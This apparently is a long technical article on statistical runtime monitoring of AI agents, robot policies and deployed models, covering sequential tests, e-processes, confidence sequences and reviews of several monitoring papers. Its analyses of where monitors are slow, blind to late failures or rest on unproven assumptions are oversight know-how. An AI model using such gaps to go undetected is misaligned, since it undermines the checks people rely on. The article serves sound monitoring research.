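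No choice of rates helps if the score does not distinguish good runs from bad. In Morandi's real debates, the score distinguished them on one task but not on another. After each round, a language model judge scored how far the three debaters agreed. From 40 practice questions per task, Morandi estimated how these scores are distributed when the final answer is right and when it is wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two distributions were far apart. The SPRT stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used 4.06 model calls per question, against 15 for a fixed five-round debate. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the debaters agreed just as firmly on wrong answers as on right ones, so the sum had almost no drift. There, 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds, using twice as many model calls as the fixed debate.

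Morandi reads the second result as a useful warning that the score carries no information. That is fair, but the divergence estimated from the practice questions was already close to zero, so a designer could have seen the problem before running the test. The saving on GSM8K also looks smaller next to a simple vote without debate, which took three calls and got 99% of answers right, compared with 97% for the SPRT.

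### Correlated steps

When one flag makes the next more likely, the product of per-step ratios counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the checker in the flag example looks only at every other step and repeats its last verdict in between. A healthy run still has flags on 10% of its steps, but they come in pairs, and each pair adds 2.77 to the sum even though the second flag adds no new information. This raises the one-sided monitor's false-alarm rate from just under 3% to about 12%.

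The true likelihood ratio multiplies conditional ratios,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{f_1(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{f_0(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})},$$

and a repeated verdict, which is certain once the previous one is known, contributes a factor of 1. With this ratio the bound on false alarms holds again, because the proof never used independence. The optimality theorem does not carry over. The practical difficulty is that someone has to model how each score depends on all earlier ones, or estimate the ratio from past runs.

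Moderate correlation may do less damage. Morandi simulated debates with correlated scores and a 5% target for each type of error. With independent scores, the test wrongly declared agreement in 1.5% of debates. That rose to 2.6% at a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring rounds, 4.4% at 0.41 and 6.5% at 0.6. Most of the increase stayed within the 5% target because overshoot had made the test stricter than necessary. But these debates lasted eight rounds at most, so the figures are weak evidence about runs of a hundred steps.

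### Testing an agent over many runs

AgentAssay, an open-source framework for testing agents, instead uses the SPRT to check whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or underlying model has caused a regression, meaning that the agent fails more often. Each observation is a whole run that either passes or fails. The null hypothesis is that the pass rate is at least θ, and the alternative is that it has dropped to θ − δ or lower. The framework reports a regression and blocks the release if the test reaches the upper boundary, and it passes the new version if the test reaches the lower one.

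In AgentAssay's worked example, θ is 90%, δ is 10 percentage points, α is 5% and β is 10%. A fixed test needs about 109 runs. The framework's documentation says the SPRT needs 52 runs on average if the pass rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The second figure seems too low. The test uses the same numbers as the flag monitor designed for 20%, with failed runs in place of flagged steps. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 runs at either pass rate, which is still about half as many as the fixed test needs.

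The reported reduction was larger in the framework's experiments, which used 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer, across four language models and three kinds of task. However, every agent passed every run, and without failures the SPRT always stops after the same number of runs, which would be 20 with the settings of the worked example. The 78% therefore shows how quickly the test accepts a perfect record. Because no pass rate fell, the experiments don't show how quickly or how often the SPRT would catch a real regression.

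AgentAssay also recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario and describes it as adequate for drops of 15 percentage points or more. For a drop from 90% to 75%, Wald's formula gives an average of 26 runs, ignoring overshoot, so a limit of 30 would leave many of these tests undecided.

The two-sided SPRT is much better suited to deciding whether to clear a version than to monitoring a run in progress. Separate runs are closer to independent than successive steps are, and a version's pass rate should stay the same during the test, so it makes sense to clear a version and stop testing. Here α is the chance of blocking a sound version, and it does not limit how many healthy runs a monitor would interrupt. Stopping the test early avoids runs that have not started, but each run in the test continues to its end, even if it is going badly.

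*Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a method for halting individual runs. Simple linear classifiers use the language model's internal activations to predict failure from the first round of interaction. The method checks the run at several early rounds, and the user sets the share of eventually successful runs that must pass every check. A share of 90% corresponds to a run-level false-alarm rate of 10%. At that setting, the sequence of checks saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more compute than the best single check. The method sets its thresholds from past runs without assuming any distribution of scores, so it doesn't need the two known distributions that Wald's test requires.

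## E-processes and the guarantee that holds at every step

Few designers know either of the two distributions that Wald's test requires. E-processes keep the false-alarm guarantee of the one-sided likelihood ratio but need much less information, often only a limit on the average score of a healthy run. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

### Betting that the agent will fail

A monitor can measure the evidence that a run is failing by computing, step by step, the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that it is. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each step, stakes part of it on the next score, at odds that would be fair if the run were healthy. In a healthy run, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average. If the 1 unit nevertheless grows to 20, the gambler was either very lucky or right about the run. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and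 safe anytime-valid inference*, the principle of using wealth as a measure of evidence goes back at least to Jean Ville's work in 1939.

In the flag example, let *x* be 1 if the checker flags a step and 0 if it doesn't. A suitable bet multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\lambda(x-0.1),$$

where λ sets the size of the stake. The average of *x* in a healthy run is 0.1, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the value of λ. The stake can lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Above 10, an unflagged step would leave the gambler in debt.

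With λ = 10/3, a flagged step multiplies the wealth by 4 and an unflagged step multiplies it by 2/3. These are the likelihood ratios 0.4/0.1 and 0.6/0.9, so the gambler's wealth equals the test statistic of the one-sided SPRT. Multiplying the healthy probabilities by the payoffs gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which add up to 1 and therefore form a probability distribution. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution, every exactly fair bet is a likelihood ratio against it for the same reason, so choosing a bet means choosing an alternative.

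### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity, computed from one batch of data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth after exactly 100 steps is an e-value.

A test martingale describes the wealth over time. It starts at 1, never becomes negative and, in a healthy run, satisfies

$$E[M_t\mid\text{the run up to step }t-1]=M_{t-1}$$

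at every step. If some bets are worse than fair, the equals sign becomes ≤ and the process is a test supermartingale.

An e-process only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. *Betting on Bets* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which each of those distributions must have a test supermartingale that the e-process never exceeds. Every test martingale is an e-process, but some e-processes rise on average at certain steps of a healthy run, which a test supermartingale can't do.

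The difference matters when healthy runs come in several kinds. Suppose the checker flags 10% of steps in ordinary healthy runs, 70% in healthy runs where the agent has to poll a slow server, and 40% in failing runs, and the monitor has no information about which kind of run it is watching. Each bet must then have an average payoff of at most 1 at both healthy rates. Since 40% is halfway between 10% and 70%, the average payoff in a failing run is halfway between the two healthy averages. It is therefore also at most 1, and the gambler can't profit from a failure. At a threshold of 20, no test supermartingale would catch more than 5% of the failing runs.

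The solution is to play two games at once, one against the 10% rate and one against the 70% rate, and to report the smaller of the two fortunes. Whichever healthy rate is true, the smaller fortune never exceeds the fortune in the game against that rate, so it is an e-process. In a failing run both fortunes grow, and the slower one gains about 21% per step and passes 20 after roughly 16 steps. Real cases of this kind include tests of exchangeability, where the order of the data carries no information under the null hypothesis.

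### Ville's inequality and the threshold of 1/α

The rule for halting is the same as for the one-sided SPRT: raise the alarm the first time the wealth reaches 1/α. Its guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let *T* be the step at which the wealth first reaches 1/α, and suppose that the gambler stops betting at step *T* or at some fixed step *N*, whichever comes first. Stopping just means staking nothing from then on, so in a healthy run the expected wealth is still at most 1. Runs that have reached the threshold hold at least 1/α, and all other runs hold at least 0. Therefore

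$$1\ \ge\ E[M_{\min(T,N)}]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,P(T\le N),$$

which gives *P*(*T* ≤ *N*) ≤ α. Since this is true for every *N*, it also holds for a run without an end. The same argument covers e-processes, because the first inequality is part of their definition. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value at one fixed time.

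Failure can still be unlikely when the wealth reaches 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, because the wealth is not the odds of failure. If one run in 100 fails, the odds of failure before the run are 1 to 99, and a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

In the flag example, the actual false-alarm rate is just under 3%, not 5%. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the gap exactly. For a threshold *b* and a horizon of *N* steps,

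$$1=b\,P(T_b\le N)+V+D+R .$$

*V* is the average overshoot, counting runs without an alarm as zero. *D* is the wealth the gambler expects to lose through bets that are worse than fair, and *R* is the expected wealth in runs that have not crossed by step *N*. If the wealth is a likelihood ratio, *R* is also the share of failing runs the monitor misses. In the flag example with *b* = 20 and *N* = 100, the four terms are about 0.56, 0.44, 0 and 0, so overshoot accounts for the whole gap. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* treats overshoot as a minor effect in practice, but here a single flag quadruples the wealth and often takes it well past 20.

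A designer who can calculate how the wealth behaves in healthy runs can sometimes justify a lower threshold. In the flag example, a threshold of 13 gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% and raises the alarm about one step earlier. The gain is larger when the evidence is weaker. In one example by de la Peña and colleagues, which tests a fair coin against a 60% rate of heads over 150 tosses, lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises recall from 64.0% to 71.3%. The false-alarm rate stays just under 5%, but only up to toss 150. The calculation also requires the distribution of healthy scores, which is unknown for many monitors.

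### Choosing the stake

The guarantee holds for any stake, so the choice affects only recall and delay. Choosing the stake that maximizes expected wealth in a failing run leads to poor recall, a mistake statisticians call betting the farm. In the flag example, that stake is λ = 10, which multiplies the wealth by 10 at a flag and by 0 otherwise. The expected multiplier per step is then 4, against 2 for λ = 10/3. But after one unflagged step the wealth stays at zero, so the monitor catches a failing run only if the checker flags both of the first two steps, which happens 16% of the time.

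A better target is the expected logarithm of the wealth, which John Kelly proposed in 1956. Logarithms add up over successive bets, so their average determines long-run growth. In a failing run, the average logarithm of one multiplier is

$$0.4\ln(1+0.9\lambda)+0.6\ln(1-0.1\lambda),$$

which is largest at λ = 10/3. More generally, when both hypotheses are single distributions, no bet has a higher expected logarithm than the likelihood ratio. The maximum here is 0.311, the same drift as in the SPRT, so the wealth reaches 20 after ln 20/0.311 ≈ 9.6 steps on average. That figure ignores overshoot. The exact average is just under 12.

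Log-optimal bets don't always raise the earliest alarm at a given α. They are proven to minimize the expected time to the threshold only in the limit as α approaches zero. At α = 0.05, two flags in a row bring the log-optimal gambler's wealth to 16, just short of the threshold of 20, while a stake of λ = 3.9 would bring it to 20.3 and raise the alarm one flag earlier. Log-optimal bets also don't maximize the share of failures caught before a deadline, and they are optimal only against the failing rate that the designer assumed. Validity alone doesn't guarantee detection, since a gambler who never bets has a wealth of 1 forever, which is a valid e-process that never raises an alarm. Polson and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratio takes about ln *b* divided by the drift to reach a threshold *b*, and they point out that validity alone gives an e-process no such guarantee of speed.

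### What betting adds to the likelihood ratio

So far the bets have only reproduced Wald's test, but they become more useful when the designer knows less. Suppose a verifier gives each step a suspicion score *x* between 0 and 1, and the designer knows only that healthy scores average at most 0.1. A likelihood ratio would require the full distribution of the scores, but the bet 1 + λ(*x* − 0.1) still works because its expected payoff depends only on their mean.

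The steps don't have to be independent either, as long as the next score averages at most 0.1 given everything that has happened so far in the run. The checker that repeats its last verdict violates this condition, unless the gambler bets nothing on the repeats.

Stakes can also adapt to the run, as long as the gambler fixes each one before seeing the score it applies to. One approach estimates the failing rate from the scores so far and uses that estimate to set the next bet, with some smoothing to avoid staking everything. Another splits the initial money between several fixed bets, which protects against a wrongly assumed failing rate and adds little delay. For example, the gambler could put half a unit on the bet designed for a 40% flag rate and half on the one designed for 20%. The total reaches 20 by the time either half has grown 40-fold. Ignoring overshoot, that takes at most about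 12 steps at a true rate of 40%, compared with 10 for the best single bet, and about 83 steps at 20%, compared with 67.

### Checking a barrier certificate during a run

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, by Zhipeng Cao and colleagues, uses all three of these freedoms. A barrier certificate is a nonnegative function *B* of a controlled system's state that is at least 1 outside the safe region. It must also satisfy a drift condition, which requires that from any state, the expected value of *B* after the next step is no higher than its present value. If the drift condition holds, *B* divided by its starting value is a test supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the system leaves the safe region with probability at most $B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the initial state.

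Engineers often train *B* on data, so the drift condition may be false or may stop holding when the environment changes. The monitor tests the drift condition as its null hypothesis and needs no calibration runs to do so. If $\delta_{t+1}$ is the change in *B* from step $t$ to step $t+1$, the bet multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda_t\delta_{t+1}$, whose expected value is at most 1 as long as *B* doesn't rise on average. *B* can't fall below zero, so a stake $\lambda_t$ of at most $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

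The stake follows recent changes in *B*. The monitor keeps a running sum *S* of past changes and a running sum *Q* of their squares, shrinking both by 8% before each new entry, and sets

$$\lambda_t=\min\left\{\max\left(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},0\right),\ 100,\ \frac1{B(x_t)}\right\},$$

with a tiny constant added to $Q_t$ to avoid division by zero. If *B* has been falling lately, the stake is zero and the wealth stays where it is. The shrinking matters because a plain sum of all changes is just the present value of *B* minus its starting value, so an early fall could hide a later rise. For comparison, Cao and colleagues also tested a direct monitor that always stakes the maximum. Its wealth is simply $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$.

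They also let the threshold vary over a run of at most *K* steps. At step *t* it is $a^{K-t}/\alpha$, where *a* is a "patience" parameter. With *a* > 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α by the end, which can only remove or delay alarms compared with a constant threshold of 1/α. The false-alarm rate stays within α. With *a* < 1, the threshold starts low, which speeds up early alarms but raises the limit on the false-alarm rate to $\alpha a^{-(K-1)}$.

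Cao and colleagues show that no boundary fixed in advance can drop below 1/α and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for every evidence process. For example, suppose α = 0.05, so 1/α = 20, but the boundary is 10 at some step. Suppose also that the wealth stays at 1 until that step, then jumps to 10 with probability 10% or falls to 0 with probability 90%. Every bet is fair, yet the false-alarm rate is 10%. The lower thresholds of de la Peña and colleagues don't contradict this result, because they depend on a known healthy distribution that rules out such jumps.

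The researchers simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 5% and up to 400 steps per run. On two systems with provably valid certificates, the adaptive monitor's false-alarm rate under a constant threshold was 0.9% in the worst starting state, against 4.8% for the direct monitor. On two systems with invalid certificates, the adaptive monitor had an alarm rate above 5% from 82% and 79% of starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the direct monitor. These percentages are shares of starting states rather than recall, since a state counts even if the monitor flags just 6% of its runs. Under the patient boundary, the study's default, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of all runs on each invalid system.

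An alarm here means that the certificate is no longer supported, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In one of the two invalid systems, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe region. In the other, 43% of runs left the safe region, and stopping at the alarm cut that to 23%.

The robot experiment used π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, on three simulated household tasks. The researchers injected six kinds of fault, such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand, across 180 runs of up to 300 steps. The robot locked its arm when the monitor raised an alarm. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the runs. The table shows how the boundary changed the result at α = 10%.

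| Boundary | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (*a* < 1) | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant (*a* = 1) | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Patient (*a* > 1) | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The impatient boundary produced only six more alarms than the constant one but halved the number of exits, so most of its benefit came from earlier alarms. Some faults still pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Stopping also didn't help the policy complete the task. It completed 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it under the impatient boundary, and only a later correction of the policy's commands raised that to 101.

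None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm under any boundary, but 30 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The formal limits in the table apply only if the learned barrier satisfies the drift condition on the healthy robot. The researchers trained each barrier on 20 runs and didn't prove that it satisfies this condition.

### Supermartingale certificates and local failures

In the same month, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presented a broader framework. Supermartingale certificates include barrier certificates as well as functions that prove other properties, such as that a system will eventually reach its goal. All of them place a condition on the function's expected change. The monitor bets on a score, which it computes by subtracting the allowed change from the observed change and dividing by the largest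 possible loss. The score is always at least −1, and it averages at most 0 while the certificate holds.

This monitor runs many betting accounts instead of one, with different ways of predicting the next score. Some give more weight to recent steps, and others to past steps in which the system was in a similar state. The monitor also keeps some money in reserve and opens new accounts during the run, which helps when a violation begins late. It guarantees that the probability of an alarm before the first violation is at most α, even in runs where the certificate later fails.

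Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a lower bound on recall, which is rare for monitors of this kind. If each score averages at least ε during a violation and never exceeds 1, an account that holds capital ρ and always stakes ε/2 raises the alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha\rho\gamma}$$

steps. The bound is very cautious. With the score *x* − 0.1 from the flag example, ε is 0.3, and a guarantee of 90% recall takes 471 steps for an account that starts with the full unit. The log-optimal bet needs about 12 on average.

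Predicting from similar states made the largest difference in the experiments. Across 18 altered settings of three control systems, a monitor that did this raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for one that weighted all past steps equally and 28% for one that favoured recent steps. In a simulated building that had lost 8% of its heating, the certificate failed only in certain states, which made up a quarter of the run. Only the state-based monitor detected the failure, and it did so in all 50 runs. But its median delay was 3,043 observations, and still 732 when the building had lost 12% of its heating. A language-model agent that stops after 100 steps would finish long before such an alarm.

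Together, the two studies suggest that splitting money between bets does little harm, provided the bets can pause. Giacobbe and colleagues found that an equal mixture was often only slightly slower than the best single account. Their accounts adapt, and stake nothing after a run of unfavourable scores. Cao and colleagues found that mixtures of fixed stakes did far worse than their adaptive stake, because fixed stakes keep losing money while *B* falls.

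### Stopping a chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, and often keeps writing long after the answer has settled. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses betting to decide when to stop the chain. A false alarm in this setting means stopping too soon.

Their program, CES, splits the text at blank lines and makes the model state a provisional answer after each chunk. The best signal was stability, the number of consecutive chunks with the same answer, capped at eight and divided by eight. One gambler bets that the smoothed signal will be above its own slow-moving average, and CES accepts the provisional answer when that gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and CES gives up on the problem if this bet succeeds first.

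For accepting an answer, the null hypothesis is that the signal's next deviation from its slow average has an expected value of at most zero, given the text so far. Under this hypothesis, Ville's inequality limits the chance of stopping to α. Lee and colleagues assume this fair-bet condition and don't prove it for any model. They acknowledge that the slow average lags behind the signal, so a gradual rise can violate the condition. Stability rises whenever the model repeats itself, whether or not the repeated answer is right.

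Measurements by Lee and colleagues show how far real text departs from the assumption. Under the null hypothesis, the average final wealth would be at most 1. Across 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, the first gambler's average ranged from 158 to 1,118. They offer a weaker bound that multiplies α by this average, but at α = 0.1 the bound is at least 15.8, and a bound above 1 does not limit a probability. The second gambler's average was below 1 in eight of the 12 combinations, so the assumption is more plausible for giving up than for accepting an answer.

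At α = 0.1, CES accepted a wrong answer in 26% of all runs when the model would have got the problem right by continuing. At α = 0.01, it still did so in 13% of all runs. α therefore controls how cautiously CES stops, but its value is not an error rate. CES did well as a practical rule. With at most half the usual tokens, it averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 44% for the best competing rule, which had used 50 calibration runs. Full-length reasoning reached 73%.

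*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents an earlier rule with a similar weakness. The rule bets on how much more probable the generated text is under the full model than under a deliberately weakened one. The bet requires the expected value of this quantity at each step, which is unknown, so the program estimates it from recent text and adds a safety margin. Shihab and colleagues checked the margin by experiment. On a set of school mathematics problems with a target of 10%, the rate of premature stops was 8.3% with the default margin and 12.4% without one.

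If that design's estimates were exact, the gambler would have no advantage in any run, and the rule would stop at most 10% of runs. The reported savings, 22% to 28% of tokens compared with other sequential rules, would be hard to achieve with so few stops. The wealth probably grows because the estimates lag behind the true mean, which violates the fair-bet condition. The guarantee also covers only whether the text contains enough information, and without a further check, 13% to 23% of the stopped answers were wrong.

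For barrier certificates, the null hypothesis follows from the mathematical condition the certificate is supposed to satisfy. A language model's confidence or stability has no such condition, so the designer must either assume how the signal behaves or learn its behavior from past runs, as E-valuator does.

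## Confidence sequences for a rate that is watched continuously

An e-process measures the evidence against one particular value, such as a healthy flag rate of 10%, but doesn't estimate the rate itself. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the rate after every step, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true rate.

### One guarantee for every step

Write θ for the true rate and $C_t$ for the interval after step *t*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval satisfies

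$$P(\theta\in C_t)\ge 0.95\quad\text{for each } t \text{ chosen in advance},$$

whereas a 95% confidence sequence satisfies

$$P(\theta\in C_t\ \text{for every } t\ge1)\ge 0.95 .$$

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, describe the ordinary interval as allocating its whole 5% error probability to a single sample size, and the confidence sequence as spreading it over infinitely many. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that the sequence's guarantee holds even at steps chosen in hindsight. An engineer can pick the most alarming step from the log of a finished run, and the interval at that step still contains the true rate with probability at least 95%.

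Confidence sequences and e-processes are two forms of the same thing. Give each candidate value *v* its own gambler, who bets that the true rate is not *v*, and call that gambler's wealth $E_t(v)$. The interval at step *t* holds every value whose e-process has not yet reached 1/α:

$$C_t=\{v: E_s(v)<1/\alpha\ \text{for every } s\le t\}.$$

The confidence sequence excludes the true rate only if the wealth of the gambler betting against that rate reaches 1/α, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most α. No correction for the number of gamblers is needed, because only one of the infinitely many gamblers bets against the true rate. A monitor that raises an alarm when the interval excludes the healthy rate is equivalent to the e-process test of that rate.

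Under this definition, a value that drops out never returns, which keeps the intervals narrow but assumes that the rate is constant. If the rate drifts, the interval can become empty. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend using only the current wealth when the rate may change, and many of their intervals then cover the average rate so far.

They trace the idea back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. Most of the early work assumed a known family of distributions. Howard and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, extended the method to data about which little is known, such as scores that merely stay within fixed limits. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas built intervals directly from bets. As *CELEUS* (2026) describes their method, each gambler divides the initial money between a bet that the rate is above *v* and a bet that it is below. With an equal split, the wealth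 is

$$E_t(v)=\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i^{+}(x_i-v)\bigr)+\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1-\lambda_i^{-}(x_i-v)\bigr).$$

The stakes can adapt to earlier scores, so the intervals shrink faster when the scores vary little.

### The normal mixture and its price

One widely used sequence has a closed formula. Suppose that each score has standard deviation σ, and let *S* be the sum of the differences between the scores so far and a candidate mean μ. For a fixed stake λ, the wealth

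$$\exp\left(\lambda S-\lambda^2\sigma^2t/2\right)$$

is a test martingale if the scores are independent and normal with mean μ. To avoid relying on a single stake, the method of mixtures averages the wealth over a normal distribution of λ with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. With *V* = σ²*t*, the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V+\rho}}\,\exp\left(\frac{S^2}{2(V+\rho)}\right).$$

Keeping the values of μ for which this is below 1/α gives the interval

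$$\bar x_t\pm\frac1t\sqrt{(V+\rho)\ln\frac{V+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}} .$$

The tuning parameter ρ determines the step at which the interval is narrowest relative to the standard error. The designer has to choose ρ before seeing the data. At α = 0.05, the best choice for a target step *m* is ρ = σ²*m*/8.2. The table shows half-widths for σ = 1 and a sequence tuned to step 100.

| Step | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio |
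|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 1.209 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.304 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.103 | 1.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 1.82 |

At best, the confidence sequence is 55% wider than the ordinary interval. The ratio of their widths increases slowly at steps after 100 and more steeply at steps further before it, so if the run length is uncertain, it is safer to tune for a step that is too early than for one that is too late. The Bonferroni interval for 100 looks is 78% wider than the ordinary interval and is valid only up to step 100.

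In the long run, the normal mixture is wider than necessary, because its width relative to the standard error grows like $\sqrt{\ln t}$, while the law of the iterated logarithm allows growth as slow as $\sqrt{\ln\ln t}$. Howard and colleagues also give a formula with the slower growth, but at step 100 its half-width is 0.40. They prefer the mixture for most practical work because it stays narrower over about three orders of magnitude.

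A known step limit allows narrower intervals. Mathis and Waudby-Smith guarantee coverage only between a first step *m* and a last step Δ*m*. If the last step is ten times the first, the interval needs about 2.8 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.04 for the mixture at its narrowest. The guarantee is a large-sample approximation that becomes exact only as *m* grows, so it suits a stream that begins with several hundred observations better than an agent that might need halting at step 10.

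### Why the interval is slower in the flag example

A flag is either 0 or 1, and any score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The normal mixture with σ² = 1/4 remains valid for such scores, whatever their distribution. In a run that fails from the start, about 40% of steps have flags, so the interval excludes the healthy rate once its half-width falls below 30 percentage points. This takes 26 steps if the designer tuned the sequence to about that length, and 29 if they tuned it to step 100.

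The likelihood ratio for 40% against 10% needs only about 10 steps. The next table shows where the difference comes from, assuming that exactly 40% of the steps so far have been flagged and ignoring overshoot.

| Method | Step at which it rules out 10% |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for a failing rate of 40% | 10 |
| Mixture of likelihood ratios for all failing rates | 14 |
| Normal mixture with variance 1/4, lower limit only | 22 |
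| Normal mixture with variance 1/4, both limits | 26 |

Not knowing the failing rate costs about four steps. The second method replaces the single rate of 40% with an average over all rates *q* from 0 to 1. If *k* of the first *t* steps have flags, the evidence against a candidate rate *p* is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{t-k}\,dq}{p^k(1-p)^{t-k}} .$$

Jean Ville used this mixture as early as 1939. It needs independent steps with a constant flag rate but no guess about failing runs.

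The variance bound delays the alarm by another eight steps, because the flag's variance is only 0.09 in a healthy run. Computing an upper limit as well adds four more steps, because half of the error budget then goes to a limit that never triggers an alarm. A monitor that only has to halt failing runs should therefore use just a lower limit.

The variance bound is even looser for rare events. If 1% of actions violate a rule, the true standard deviation is about 0.1, and assuming 0.5 makes the interval five times as wide as necessary. Howard and colleagues address this with an empirical-Bernstein sequence, which replaces *V* with the sum of squared differences between each score and a prediction made before it, such as the average so far. In their simulations with a 1% rate, this sequence was nearly as narrow as one designed for yes-or-no data. A plain normal mixture with an estimated variance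 was narrower still, but it excluded the true rate too often.

A failure that begins late takes much longer to detect, because the interval describes the average over the whole run. Suppose the flag rate rises from 10% to 40% after 50 healthy steps. The average is only 15% after ten failing steps and reaches 25% at step 100. The two-sided interval tuned to that step then runs from 9.8% to 40.2%, which still includes 10%, so the run ends without an alarm. The mixture over all rates would raise an alarm at step 84, after 34 failing steps instead of 14. The likelihood ratio for 40% would need about 45 failing steps. The mixture is faster because it also includes lower rates such as 25%.

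GLIDE suggests averaging only over the most recent batches, which makes the monitor more sensitive to recent changes. But each new window is in effect a new test, so a 5% limit per window no longer holds for the whole run.

### When the size of the rate matters

A confidence sequence gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate in a single 100-step run. With 40 flags in 100 steps, the mixture over all rates gives an interval from 25% to 56%, which is enough to call the run unhealthy but not much more. Intervals are more useful for estimating a violation rate across a very long run or a stream of runs. If each run counts as one observation, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the variance bound gives a half-width of 4.8 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 1.5 points after 10,000. The operator can check the interval daily and decide at any time that the rate is too high, acceptably low or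 not yet clear. For a stream of runs, α is the probability that at least one interval in the whole stream is wrong, not a run-level false-alarm rate.

Measurement can also stop once the interval is narrow enough. *CELEUS* uses this to evaluate language models on a fixed pool of questions, where every answer costs money to grade. It grades the most informative questions first, fills in estimated scores for the rest, and corrects for both to keep the estimate unbiased. In experiments, it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than competing methods.

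### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) applied confidence sequences to deployed classifiers rather than agents. They reasoned that a change in the incoming data doesn't always matter, so an alarm should sound only when the model's errors have become noticeably more common.

Before deployment, the operator computes an upper limit *U* on the error rate from a labelled sample of ordinary data. During deployment, the monitor updates a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate so far, and raises the alarm when

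$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If *U* is wrong with probability at most 2.5% and the sequence of lower limits is ever wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole deployment.

In one simulation with 1,000 labelled examples, *U* was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. The error rate must therefore rise by roughly ε plus 2.5 points, plus the uncertainty in $L_t$, before the monitor can raise an alarm. In another experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, with ε set to 10 points. Only one of the distortions they tried, which shifted and deformed the digits, consistently triggered the alarm, although it looked the least harmful to a person.

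The choice of confidence sequence depends on whether the error rate can drift. The betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require every observation to have the same mean. The empirical-Bernstein sequence allows the mean to change, and in the simulations the betting intervals were generally tighter only when there were few observations. The empirical-Bernstein sequence is therefore the sensible default for a deployed model.

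The monitor can only use predictions whose correct answers eventually become known, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for true labels by using labels from a second model. The method uses a few true labels to measure and correct the second model's bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model's labels are poor.

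The test used a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 labels from a second model at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used true labels alone. It came earlier with a stronger second model, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1. That is still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%.

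Part of this delay occurs because the average still includes data from the earlier, healthy period. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead bet against the hypothesis that the risk stays within its limit. Zhang and colleagues class this approach with methods that look for violations at individual moments, whereas their own looks for lasting deterioration. Monitoring without true labels is also possible, but it requires assumptions about how good the model's own error estimates are. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, such a monitor raised no alarm, while the method with a few true labels took about 160 steps to raise one.

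### Certifying answers before release

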